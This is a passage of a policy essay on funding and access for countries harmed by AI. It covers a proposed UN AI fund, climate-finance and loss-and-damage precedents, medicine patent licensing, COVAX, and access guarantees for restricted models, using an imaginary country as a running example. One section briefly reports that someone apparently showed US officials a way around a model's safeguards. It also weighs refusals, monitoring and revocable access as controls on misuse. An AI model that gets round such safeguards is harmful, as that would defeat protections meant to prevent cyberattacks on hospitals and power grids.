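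In February 2026, at the AI summit in New Delhi, Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion. He described this as less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). That is true only of the few companies that take in more than $300 billion a year. The UN has made more progress with non-cash help. In July 2026, AI centres from 19 countries and organisations, including China, India, Germany and Kenya, formed a network that plans to share courses, computing power and data, according to Fudan University, whose centre helped organise it.

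### What $3 billion would buy

Guterres expects most recipients to be among the 92 countries that the UN classes as least developed, landlocked and developing, or small island states. About 1.4 billion people live in them, so $3 billion comes to a single payment of roughly $2 each, or about 70 cents a year if spread over three years. Talava, the imaginary country of 20 million people, would get about $43 million in total if it qualified, compared with estimated losses of $300 million to $800 million every year.

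Dividing the money equally between countries would give each one $33 million, or about 24 cents per person in Ethiopia and more than $3,000 per person in Tuvalu, which has some 10,000 people. Equal shares make some sense because Guterres expects the first stage to cost about the same everywhere. Any country needs at least one national AI centre, some computing power and a few trained officials. For Talava, $33 million would run the 1,000-chip cluster described earlier for a little over two years.

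The fund would therefore be aid for building skills and equipment, not compensation for people who lose their jobs to AI. Guterres argues that it is also an investment, since neglected regions could become new markets for AI companies. The amount is not large for an international fund. The Green Climate Fund, the UN's main climate fund, arranged that much in a single year, according to its *GCF financing tops USD 3 billion for consecutive record year* (2026).

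### The promise of $100 billion a year

At the Copenhagen climate talks in 2009, rich countries promised to provide or mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, and later extended the promise to 2025. The OECD, to which most of the paying countries belong, adds up government money, finance from development banks, export credits, and private investment that public money helped to attract. The second column below shows its totals adjusted for US consumer price inflation.

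| Year | OECD total, $ billion | In 2009 dollars, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 83.3 | 69.0 |
| 2021 | 89.6 | 70.9 |
| 2022 | 115.9 | 85.0 |
| 2023 | 132.8 | 93.5 |
| 2024 | 136.7 | 93.5 |

Rich countries first provided $100 billion a year in climate finance in 2022, two years late, according to IISD's *Developed countries surpass USD 100 billion in climate finance in 2022*. They then went well past that amount, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). Over the five years they delivered $558 billion, more than the $500 billion they had promised. But the promise did not allow for inflation, and in 2009 dollars they have never reached $100 billion in a year. Inflation would also erode a 13-year pledge of AI money unless the pledge rose with prices or, like the Windfall Clause, with world output.

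Still, climate finance totals for 2022 to 2024 were well above what the OECD had projected in 2021 from governments' own plans, according to Argus Media's *Rich nations beat $100bn climate finance goal in 2023-4* (2026). A single public target and a yearly count probably helped by making the shortfall embarrassing. The Global Fund for AI has a target but no agreed date for reaching it and no list of who owes what.

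Public money has been less reliable than the total suggests. It fell by 2.6% in 2024, to $101.6 billion, while private finance rose by a third, according to AFP's *Rich nations topped $100bn climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024*. Direct finance from one government to another fell from $50.2 billion to $43.9 billion. Raphael Jachnik, who led the OECD's count, attributed this partly to an unusually high figure the year before. The OECD will not have the data for 2025 until 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet check whether rich countries kept the promise in its final year.

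In 2024 governments set a new climate finance goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, which many developing countries consider far too low. To meet it, climate finance would have to grow by about 7.4% a year from its 2024 level, compared with 2.9% in 2024, although the new goal counts some money that the old one left out. Governments also want $1.3 trillion a year from all sources by 2035, an aim they repeated at the 2025 talks in Brazil, according to de Carvalho (2025). The next talks, in Turkey, ended in November 2026 without agreement on an overall "pact", as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported. The final dispute was about fossil fuels, but many developing countries also found the draft weak on finance, according to Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026).

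### Loans and relabelled aid

Most public climate finance consists of loans, and the OECD counts each loan at its full value even though the borrower has to repay it. Suppose a foreign development bank lends Talava $100 million for ten years at 2% interest, with the principal due at the end. If private lenders would charge 7%, the lower rate is worth about $35 million to Talava in today's money. The OECD would still count the full $100 million, and it would count the same amount if the bank charged 7% and Talava saved nothing. The charity Oxfam estimated that the real value of the $115.9 billion counted for 2022 was at most $35 billion.

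Loans can be useful when they pay for something that earns money, such as a solar farm, but they make little sense as compensation because the recipient has to repay them. Guterres recommends grants for countries in tier 0 and loans mainly for countries further along. That seems right, but a fund under pressure to announce a large total would be tempted to lend more.

Loans and private investment also favour countries that can repay. Low-income countries received only 7% of climate finance in 2024, and private money went mostly to middle-income countries, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. Unless a rule reserved part of it for the poorest countries, AI money would probably follow the same pattern, because a data centre in Malaysia is a much safer investment than one in Malawi.

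The other long dispute is about additionality, the requirement that promised money be new. The 1992 climate convention calls for "new and additional" money but does not define what it should be additional to. Suppose a rich country gives $10 billion a year in ordinary aid. Some years later it gives $12 billion, including $4 billion for climate projects. Its total has risen by only $2 billion, so the other $2 billion of climate money must have come from schools, clinics or something else it used to support. If its aid would have grown to $13 billion anyway, none of the climate money is new.

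Campaigners suspect that governments are relabelling a shrinking aid budget, according to Hijauku's *New OECD figures show climate finance reaching $136.7bn in 2024*. The worry has become more serious since then, because aid from the main donor countries fell by 23% in 2025, according to OECD figures reported in Arasu's (2026) *UN climate fund promises $20 million for Nepal flood recovery*. A government cutting aid this fast could easily fund its share of $3 billion for AI by closing a malaria programme, which might leave Talavans worse off.

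Donors could set the baseline before anyone pays, for example by counting a country's contribution to the AI fund only if its other aid stayed at or above its average for the previous three years. Few of today's large donors would meet that condition, so they would probably not agree to it.

### The loss and damage fund

Most climate finance pays for cutting emissions or preparing for warming. The Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, which governments agreed to create in 2022, is supposed to help after climate change has done harm. It is the closest precedent for compensating countries that lose from AI.

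Legally, though, the loss and damage fund doesn't pay compensation. Rich countries feared a fund would signal that they were liable, according to Devex's *Inside the loss and damage fund's first year*. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they agreed that its article on loss and damage "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". Their 2023 decision to put the fund into operation repeats this and bases the fund on "cooperation and facilitation" instead.

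Under this wording nobody admits owing anything, so no formula links a country's contribution to its emissions. The United States has produced about a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since the Industrial Revolution but pledged $17.5 million, about 2% of the total. Rich countries resist even mild pressure to contribute. In July 2026 they objected to a decision "urging" new contributions and preferred "encouraging", although they had accepted "urging" in 2023. They also rejected a fundraising event that year, according to *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026), published by Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries.

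Countries have pledged a little over $820 million. By July 2026, about $197 million of this was still unsigned and another $128 million was signed but unpaid, so roughly two-fifths of the money had not arrived nearly three years after the first pledges. Developing countries had meanwhile sent in 176 requests worth $2.8 billion. The need is greater than that, because the fund gives at most $20 million per request in its start-up phase, according to the UN climate secretariat, UNFCCC. myRepublica's *Nepal calls for mobilizing adequate funds* reported that one campaign group estimated in 2023 that climate damage required $400 billion a year, and at that rate all the pledges so far would cover less than a day.

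According to Third World Network, the board had four requests before it in July 2026, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, totaling $77.4 million. It approved none of them. ActionAid USA's *Starved for resources* attributes this to a shortage of money, since the fund could afford only about 20 of the 176 requests and approving the first few would have used up much of the money available for the rest.

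The first award came on October 22, 2026, after a flood in August killed more than 1,400 people in Nepal and China. The board provisionally set aside $20 million for Nepal, about 0.4% of the $4.7 billion the government needs for rebuilding. Nepal must still submit a detailed spending plan for approval. Awale reports in *Not the best climate for climate finance* that some board members worried the grant would set a precedent for other countries. Eight weeks from flood to decision is fairly quick for an international fund, but by the end of September Nepal had already received about $102 million from other donors at home and abroad, five times as much as the award.

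Signed agreements may not protect the money either. Britain halved its pledge to the Green Climate Fund in 2026, and campaigners say this broke a signed agreement. At the loss and damage fund's July meeting, South Africa's Richard Sherman therefore questioned whether the board should count promissory notes as money it could spend. The World Bank, which looks after the fund's money, answered that the notes are legally binding. The loss and damage fund could run out of capital by the end of 2027. Countries at the November talks were still divided over the scale and predictability of support, according to Hong (2026) in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*.

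An AI fund on the same scale might give Talava a single payment of $20 million towards a loss of at least $300 million a year. The gap in climate money exists mainly because rich countries pay far more when they also benefit, rather than because they lack sympathy or evidence. According to the OECD, nearly two-thirds of the $136.7 billion in climate finance for 2024, or about $90 billion, went to cutting emissions, which protects donors too. That is more than 100 times all the pledges ever made to the loss and damage fund. The comparison is a little unfair, because much of the $90 billion is loans and investment that will earn a return. Even so, it suggests that governments would more readily pay Talava to inspect its port than to compensate its clerks.

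### Levies, bonds and endowments

A levy could supply money without governments having to vote for it in every budget. Guterres's favourite example is a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, an agency that helps poor countries get medicines. At that pace, about $130 million a year, a levy would take about 23 years to raise $3 billion for the AI fund.

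For AI, Guterres suggests that large technology platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. People spend roughly $6 trillion a year on online shopping, so a contribution on all of it would raise between $600 million and $3 billion a year. If it covered only AI sales, the higher rate would raise just $50 million on $100 billion of subscriptions and API use. Airlines must collect the ticket charge by law, but Guterres's contribution would be voluntary, so a platform could stop paying in any year its profits fell. In this respect, the contribution is weaker than a binding company profit pledge.

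The loss and damage fund's board has also considered levies. Climate Home News' *Loss and damage fund will launch call for proposals* (2025) reported that the board could not agree in 2025 on taxes such as one on first-class air tickets. The following July, a reference to "innovative sources" was removed from the board's fundraising decision.

Revenue from a levy can also collapse without anyone repealing it. The UN's Adaptation Fund used to receive 2% of the carbon credits from a scheme in which rich countries paid for emission cuts in poorer ones. A credit sold for more than €20 in mid-2008 but less than €1 by the end of 2012, and the fund became dependent on donations. A levy on AI profits or share prices would likewise raise less in a crash, but Talava might still need the money because its clients would not necessarily return.

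Countries that buy AI could tax it without waiting for the United States. If Talavans spend $200 million a year on foreign AI services, a 5% tax would raise $10 million. Several countries could pool such taxes and share the money according to need. But suppliers would probably pass some of the tax on to customers, so Talavans would fund part of their own compensation. The Trump administration has also threatened tariffs against countries that tax American digital companies.

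Bonds can make aid money available sooner, but they don't add to the total. Since 2006 governments have made legally binding promises to pay for vaccines over 10 to 20 years, and investors have bought bonds backed by those promises. In its first five years, the scheme nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the vaccine alliance. At 5% interest, a promise of $100 million a year for 15 years would be worth about $1.04 billion today. Borrowing in this way works well for vaccines, which protect a child for decades. It is a poor way to buy AI chips, because donors would still be paying for them ten years after they wore out. Training engineers or building power lines would be a better use of the money.

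Guterres also proposes that creditors cancel debts if the borrower spends the same amount on AI. If Talava owes a foreign government $50 million and has to spend $50 million on AI instead, it keeps the money at home but has no more to spend on anything else. It gains only if it wanted to buy AI anyway.

The Global Justice Project's *How to Get There* sets out in detail a much larger scheme, the world fund mentioned earlier. The fund's revenues would average 8% to 10% of world output up to 2060, and would at first come mostly from taxes on roughly the richest 1% of people. Aid and international organisations now receive less than 0.4%. Each country would get the same amount per inhabitant, about €1,900 a year at the peak, for climate projects, health and education. To receive the money, countries would have to meet targets, including on inequality.

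For an AI fund, the most useful part of the plan is how it would save. The plan's fund would invest nearly two-thirds of its money during the first ten years. By 2050 these investments would earn 5.8% of world output a year, about three times what the taxes would then raise, and by 2100 the fund would need no taxes. This income would make it much less dependent on each new parliament's willingness to contribute. But almost every rich country would first have to accept an enormous tax, and the Global Justice Project itself expects opposition that could extend well beyond the very rich.

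The same idea could work on a smaller scale. A $25 billion endowment, close to 1% of the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic, could pay out 4%, or $1 billion, a year for as long as its investments kept their value. Governments could also assign each rich country a fixed share of the cost, as they do for the ozone fund, but they would have to agree on the shares and then pay them.

### Where the climate parallel fails

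Carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, and countries have reasonably good records of how much coal, oil and gas they have burned. Researchers can therefore estimate how much each country has contributed to warming so far. They can also estimate how much warming raised the risk of a particular disaster. If a flood would have had a 1% chance of happening each year without warming and now has a 3% chance, warming accounts for two-thirds of the present risk.

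AI harm has no unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide. An hour of computing may help a doctor read a scan, replace a clerk, or do both at once in different countries. Adding up the compute of American companies would show which had used the most AI, but not whom each had harmed. The harm also doesn't build up in one place where scientists can measure it. As with Talava's lost contracts, the cause will usually be open to dispute.

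Climate science has not ended such arguments. Researchers found that warming had helped to destabilise the mountainside whose collapse caused Nepal's flood, while sceptics pointed to geology and recent building in the valley. Yet countries can take the dispute to court. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that a state that breaks its climate obligations may owe compensation if the breach has a sufficiently direct and certain link to the damage. No comparable treaty obliges a state to stop its companies from taking foreign customers, so Talava would struggle to claim compensation even with perfect evidence.

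Better measurement might therefore do less for compensation than one would hope. Governments already knew a great deal about past emissions when they excluded liability. An AI fund could avoid the question of blame by paying according to need or by insuring countries against a sudden fall in exports, but its supporters could then no longer argue that anyone is obliged to pay.

AI profits should be easier to tax than emissions. Emissions come from billions of engines, boilers and cows, while most AI profits go to a small number of companies with audited accounts, so tax offices could collect a levy at little cost. But most of those companies are in the United States, which could block an international levy almost alone. By contrast, other countries were able to raise climate finance when American support fell.

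AI is also moving much faster. Rich countries took 13 years to first deliver the $100 billion they had promised, and the loss and damage fund took four years from its creation to its first provisional grant. If the Global Fund for AI also took 13 years from its recommendation in 2024, its money would arrive in 2037, when a Talavan clerk who lost her job at 50 in 2024 would be 63.

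## Can access be guaranteed? Lessons from medicine patents and vaccines

An access guarantee could help a country much sooner than a fund, because an AI company can connect a new customer in a day. But the company can cut off access just as quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most capable models for everyone on the day it received an order from the US government. To protect Talava, the imaginary country in the examples, a guarantee has to specify what Talava will get and still hold when the supplier or its government would rather not deliver.

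### The terms of a guarantee

A guarantee that names a particular model soon goes out of date. Anthropic's Mythos models, which the company restricts because they are so good at hacking, went through four versions between April and November 2026. A promise of the April version would have left Talava three versions behind by November. A better guarantee would promise a model at most a few months older than the newest one the supplier sells at home. That lag also has to be shorter than the time it takes for a similar open-weight model to appear, because otherwise Talava could download that model instead.

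The agreement needs a price cap that can fall. Mythos Preview, the first version, cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the November version at $8 and $40, about a third as much. If Talava had agreed to a fixed price in April, it would now be paying about three times the current price. It could instead ask to pay no more than any comparable customer.

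The guarantee also has to specify how much Talava can use the model. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *A Mythos moment?*, estimate that a complete cyberattack takes about 100 million tokens, which cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview. At November's prices, that would be $1,600 to $3,200. Suppose Talava wants to test 200 essential systems, such as hospitals and power stations, by having the model attack each one every month. The 2,400 tests would cost about $4 million to $8 million a year. If the supplier capped Talava at 100 tests a month, half the systems would go untested each month.

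The hardest term to settle is who may cut Talava off, and why. The safeguards suggested earlier, such as long notice and an independent panel, would help against political pressure, but a supplier that sees someone using its model to attack a power grid cannot wait for a panel. The agreement could let the supplier suspend the offending account at once, but require the panel's approval to extend the suspension beyond a few days or to the whole country. It could also require the supplier to keep an older model running in the meantime. This seems practical, since Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout the June shutdown.

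### Usefulness against the risk of misuse

A supplier that worries about misuse can limit what it shares in several ways. Each of them costs the recipient something.

| Design choice | How it reduces the risk | What Talava loses |
|---|---|---|
| An older model | Defenders have had time to prepare for what it can do | Protection against attackers who have newer ones |
| A narrow model, for example for reading scans | It has few dangerous abilities to misuse | Uses that nobody planned for |
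| Built-in refusals and filters | The model turns down dangerous requests | Some legitimate work, especially in security |
| Monitored use | The supplier can spot an attack early | Privacy |
| Revocable access | The supplier can stop misuse after it starts | Security of supply |
| Limits on speed or volume | An attacker cannot run thousands of copies | Extra capacity in an emergency |
| Chips only for running models | Talava cannot train a dangerous model | The chance to build its own |

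Anthropic uses several of these together. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work, and only vetted organisations can use Mythos. The company admits that many users found the safeguards on an earlier Fable too broad. A Talavan bank testing its own defences would probably trigger them too, because its requests would look much like a criminal's.

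Monitoring is awkward for the same kind of customer. By default, Mythos users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety checks. A foreign firm could therefore hold a list of the unrepaired weaknesses of Talava's power company. Anthropic is introducing a system that runs the checks automatically on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. If it works well, Talava would give up much less privacy for the same safety.

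A supplier can risk offering its newest model if it can withdraw access, and it can risk handing over a permanent copy of an older model whose misuse would do less harm. Talava would benefit from asking for both. The new model would be more useful from day to day, and the old one would keep essential services running if the supplier cut off access to the new one.

### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The model could find and exploit hidden flaws in software that banks, power grids and governments depend on, so the company gave it only to about 50 organisations, which were to repair those flaws before attackers had similar tools. All 11 partners Anthropic named were American. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, reprinted from The New York Times, reported that Britain was the only other country with access. Britain's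 AI Security Institute tested the model, and Computer Weekly reported that British banks could use it from the end of April.

The European Commission met Anthropic at least three times in about two weeks, but they could not agree on how to share the company's Mythos model. Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, talked to Anthropic staff in San Francisco and gained "meaningful insight" but no access to the model. The Chinese embassy in Washington said that China did not know the specifics of the model and supported a peaceful and open cyberspace. Many Chinese banks and energy companies run software in which Mythos found flaws.

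German central bankers were blunter. Bundesbank president Joachim Nagel said that "all relevant institutions should have access", partly to avoid distorting competition (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). His colleague Michael Theurer urged EU authorities to ask either Anthropic or the Trump administration for the model, Becker reported for Reuters. Eduardo Levy Yeyati, an economist who advises the Inter-American Development Bank, objected that a company could restrict access using criteria that are "opaque and unappealable".

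Theurer was right to mention the administration. The White House cited security and a shortage of compute when it opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. But Anthropic told reporters that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). In early June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic expanded access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

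Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains how the company chose participants. Each had to meet security requirements, and for most of them the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to protect the most people with a scarce tool. But Talava has 20 million inhabitants, so an attack on its power company could never affect that many, however badly the company needed help.

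Ten days after the expansion, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the technique revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It still complied, and disabled both models for all customers to be sure of obeying the order.

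After the US order, some early users kept the older Mythos Preview, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026), which were more than 100 American companies and institutions (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). ENISA had to wait until September for access, about 90 days after the order (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). While ENISA waited, the EU published a plan for AI and cybersecurity that relied on negotiating access to American models (Euronews, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity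 plan amid dependence on US models*, 2026).

A contract with Anthropic alone would not have protected Talava in June, because the company could not lawfully have honored it. The American government would have to sign too. The order also happened to shut out Americans, which helped foreign users by giving American businesses a reason to want it lifted. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. If developers do this, a future government could cut off only foreigners, with much less domestic opposition.

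It is less clear how much the excluded countries lost. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and a repair to a widely used browser also protects its users in excluded countries. Mythos also had a rival within weeks. Aldasoro and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the British institute's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. ENISA got OpenAI's latest models before it got Mythos 5. But both companies are American, so the US government could cut off access to both companies' models.

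Poorer countries benefit less from other people's repairs. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) reports that their banks often install updates late and rely more on custom software from small suppliers. Nobody in California is likely to check a payroll program that only Talavan banks use. Custom software is also harder for AI to attack, which gives these banks some protection. Even so, FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide* (2026), which covers finance for poor people, predicts that models like Mythos will put developing countries further behind in dealing with cyber risks.

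### When governments override medicine patents

If a supplier refuses to share a technology, a government might try to use it without the supplier's consent. Medicine patents offer the longest record of this. The TRIPS agreement, which took effect in 1995, requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to grant patents on medicines as well as machines, lasting at least 20 years from filing. It also contains exceptions, known as flexibilities.

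The most important is the compulsory licence in Article 31, which lets a government authorise someone to use a patent without the owner's permission. The government must normally ask the owner for a licence on reasonable terms first, but it can skip this step in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. It must pay the owner adequately and allow an independent review. Goods made under the licence must mainly supply the country's own market.

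In the 1990s many governments were unsure how far they could go in overriding medicine patents. The Doha Declaration of 2001 confirmed that each WTO member may decide on what grounds to grant a compulsory licence and what counts as a national emergency. It also let the least developed countries put off medicine patents until 2016, and WTO members later extended this to 2033. But a country without a drug factory could not use a compulsory licence to make medicines itself, and the rule that licensed production must mainly supply the domestic market limited how much other countries could make for it.

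WTO members agreed on a way around this in 2003, which became Article 31bis in 2017. The importing country tells the WTO which medicine it needs and how much. The exporting country then licenses a manufacturer to make exactly that amount, with packaging or colouring that distinguishes the medicine from the original. Only Rwanda and Canada have ever completed the process. Rwanda gave notice in July 2007 that it wanted an HIV medicine, Canada licensed Apotex to make it two months later, and the first tablets left Canada in September 2008. The order totalled about 15.6 million tablets, enough to treat some 21,000 people for a year. Apotex said it would not go through the process again.

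In 2021, Bolivia tried to get 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine from a small Canadian manufacturer, but Canada never granted the licence the manufacturer needed.

In October 2020, India and South Africa asked for a suspension of WTO rules on patents, trade secrets and other intellectual property for everything needed against COVID-19. The decision members reached in June 2022 covered only vaccine patents. For five years, it lets developing countries license production without first asking the patent owner and export as much of the output as they like. Vaccines were no longer scarce by the time members agreed, and no country is known to have used the decision.

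Ordinary flexibilities have a much better record than these two export schemes. Ellen 't Hoen and colleagues (2018), writing in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, found that 89 countries used or considered using flexibilities 176 times between 2001 and 2016. Of these instances, 100 involved compulsory licences or government use of a patent, and 40 involved the exemption for the least developed countries. Governments carried out 152 of the 176.

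About 78% of the instances concerned medicines for HIV and related diseases. These medicines had an unusual advantage in that Indian companies already knew how to make them, because India did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005. A year's HIV treatment cost more than $10,000 in 2000, and in 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered it for $350. A government that overrode a patent could therefore order from a supplier that was ready to ship. The closest equivalent in AI is a developer of open-weight models, and using those models does not require overriding a patent.

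The threat of a compulsory licence can also be enough to lower a price. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the American government hinted that it might override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro, and the company cut its price from $1.77 a tablet to 95 cents. The threat was credible because other companies could make the drug. A threat by Talava to license Mythos to a local firm would not be credible, because the firm would have nothing to copy.

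### Pressure on countries that use their rights

A legal right is worth less to a country that risks retaliation for using it. When Thailand licensed generic versions of several HIV and heart medicines in 2006 and 2007, the United States put it on a list of countries with the worst records on intellectual property. The drug company Abbott withdrew its applications to sell seven new medicines there. In 2016 Colombia was considering a licence for the cancer drug imatinib when its embassy in Washington warned that this could endanger American funding for the peace process. Colombia cut the drug's price by decree and did not issue the licence.

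These cases show that governments come under pressure, but not how often they give in, because a government that gives in early may leave no record. The 152 instances that went ahead suggest that pressure often fails. But it may have been easiest to resist over HIV, because punishing a country for treating people with AIDS looked terrible. A ministry that wanted cheaper software would attract less sympathy.

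A response like Abbott's would do more damage in AI. Thailand kept the medicines it had licensed, and they worked just as well ten years later. If Talava forced a developer to hand over a model, the developer could withhold every later one, and within a year Talava's model might be worse than those it could download for free.

### COVAX and the problem of scarcity

COVAX, the scheme that pooled purchases of COVID-19 vaccines, came closer to an access guarantee than anything in patent law. The vaccine alliance Gavi ran it with the World Health Organization and CEPI, a fund for vaccine research. UNICEF handled most deliveries. COVAX aimed to supply 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but in September it cut its forecast to about 1.4 billion. It delivered its billionth dose in mid-January 2022, so it had supplied less than half of its original target by the end of 2021.

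By the end of 2021, roughly three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with about a tenth in low-income countries.

One reason was that COVAX reached the market late and with too little money. Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated in the *BMJ* that by November 2020 high-income countries, with 14% of the world's population, had reserved 51% of the doses that manufacturers had promised to buyers. Many of these countries also belonged to COVAX but bought doses for themselves first.

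COVAX also depended heavily on a single supplier, the Serum Institute of India, which was to make most of its early doses. When infections surged in March 2021, the Indian government held back exports. COVAX lost 90 million doses it had expected in March and April alone, and large shipments did not resume until late in the year. The Serum Institute, in much the same position as Anthropic in June 2026, had customers abroad but obeyed its home government.

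Donations filled part of the gap, but the donated vaccines were often close to expiry. In December 2021 poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mainly for that reason. Gavi had paid the American company Novavax $700 million in advance for vaccines that COVAX never received, and the two settled their legal dispute only in 2024, for up to $475 million in cash and credits. COVAX closed at the end of 2023 after delivering nearly 2 billion doses. It probably saved millions of lives, and it would have saved more if the doses had arrived when it promised.

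Unlike vaccines, AI does not expire or need cold storage, and a supplier can serve Talava from anywhere with an internet connection. But chips can be in short supply, just as vaccine factories can, and an hour of computing that goes to one customer cannot go to another. The White House cited a shortage of compute as one reason not to give more organisations access to Mythos. Talava also cannot stockpile access to a model the way a country can stockpile vaccines.

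A guarantee should therefore specify what happens in a shortage. It could require the supplier to cut everyone's use by the same percentage, so that if American customers lose 30%, Talava loses 30% too. Reserving particular chips in advance, in more than one country, would be safer. A refund is a poor substitute, since the attack on Talava's hospitals would be over by the time it won its case.

### What a patent licence cannot reach

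A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing how the invention works. TRIPS requires the description to be clear enough for a skilled person to carry out the invention. A chemist can also analyse a pill to find out what is in it. The developer of a closed model publishes much less, and nobody can work out the model's parameters by reading its answers. A competitor can train another model to imitate those answers, but the copy is usually weaker, and the competitor needs its own chips and engineers.

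| What a copier needs | For most pills | For a closed model | Legal tools for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Compulsory licence | Compulsory licence, if patents cover it at all | Article 31 |
| The design | Patent documents and chemical analysis | Secret parameters | Disclosure order, contract, deposit of a copy |
| Production | A generic drug factory | Scarce chips | Reserved capacity, priority orders, control of local data centres |
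| Know-how | Experienced chemists | Engineers who can run and update it | Contract to train staff |

Some vaccines are more like a closed AI model than a pill, because they are hard to copy even when patents are not enforced. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but manufacturers did not rush to copy its vaccine. The South African company Afrigen made its own version from public information, without Moderna's help. It had a laboratory-scale batch by early 2022, more than a year after the original went into use, and was still far from mass production.

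A government can try to force a company to reveal its secrets. TRIPS requires countries to protect trade secrets against dishonest commercial practices, but it has no equivalent of Article 31 for them, and lawyers disagree about how far it lets a state order disclosure. Competition law has sometimes forced companies to disclose. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give competitors the technical information they needed to connect to its systems. Microsoft took more than three years to comply fully and incurred more than €1 billion in penalties for the delay, even though the EU was one of its largest markets. Talava has much less leverage, and its courts cannot seize parameters from a server in Virginia.

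WTO rules generally forbid export bans, but their exceptions for critical shortages and national security leave chip buyers least protected when they most need protection. A government that wanted to keep its compute at home could probably use one of these exceptions.

The supplier's own government has the strongest tools for guaranteeing access. Under the Defense Production Act, the United States can order companies to fill certain contracts ahead of others. It also has arrangements with more than a dozen allies, including Britain, Japan and India, that let them request the same priority for some defence orders. A frontier state could offer something similar for Talava's hospitals and power grid. But most of the present arrangements are not legally binding, and they cover partners whose defence matters to the United States.

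Talava can get more from a contract it signs while the supplier is still willing. The contract could require the developer to train Talavan engineers and to place an encrypted copy of a model in a data centre in Talava or a neutral country. An independent custodian would release the key if access stopped without good cause. Software customers already use deposits like this in case a supplier goes bankrupt.

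After some months the copy might be no better than a free model, but it would still be useful to a hospital that had built its systems around the copied model and needed a year to switch. If the United States controlled exports of the model, the developer would need a licence to send it abroad, so Talava should want the copy in place before any dispute begins.

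## Can suppliers of data claim a share? The record of the Nagoya Protocol

Talava would get better terms from AI developers if it controlled something they needed, such as unpublished recordings of its language, workers who label training data, minerals, or a good site for a data centre. Countries rich in plants and microbes were in a similar position in the 1980s, when foreign companies could turn these organisms into drugs and seeds without paying. Their governments won the right to refuse access, which also let them charge for it. Unlike the common-inheritance argument, this right gives a claim only to whoever supplied the material.

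### How the Protocol works

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nagoya Protocol on Access to Genetic Resources* (2010) took effect in 2014 and has more than 140 members, but the United States is not one of them. It builds on the 1992 biodiversity convention, which recognises each state's control over the genetic resources on its territory. In a typical case:

1. A government decides whether outsiders need permission to collect. Some governments, including Germany's, let anyone collect freely.
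2. The user applies for "prior informed consent" and explains what it wants and why. If it also wants an Indigenous community's knowledge, such as how to use a plant as medicine, that community has to agree too.
3. The user and the provider negotiate "mutually agreed terms". This contract can cover fees, royalties, training, joint research and what happens if the user passes the material on.
4. The government issues a permit and registers it with an online clearing-house, which publishes it as an international certificate.
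5. The user's own government checks that the user had permission. In the EU, users have to declare this when they receive research funding and again when a product is nearly ready for sale.

A provider country cannot inspect a laboratory abroad, so it depends heavily on the last step. An American company that works only in the United States faces no such check.

South Africa's agreement on rooibos, a plant used for tea, applies the same principles to an entire industry. In 2010 representatives of the San people claimed a share of the proceeds because the industry had built on their traditional knowledge, and the Khoi later joined them. A study for the government found no evidence against the claim, and the industry signed an agreement in 2019. Processors pay a levy of 1.5% of the price they give farmers for the harvest. The money goes through a government fund to two trusts, one for the Khoi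 and one for the San. The first payment, in 2022, was 12.2 million rand, or a little over $700,000.

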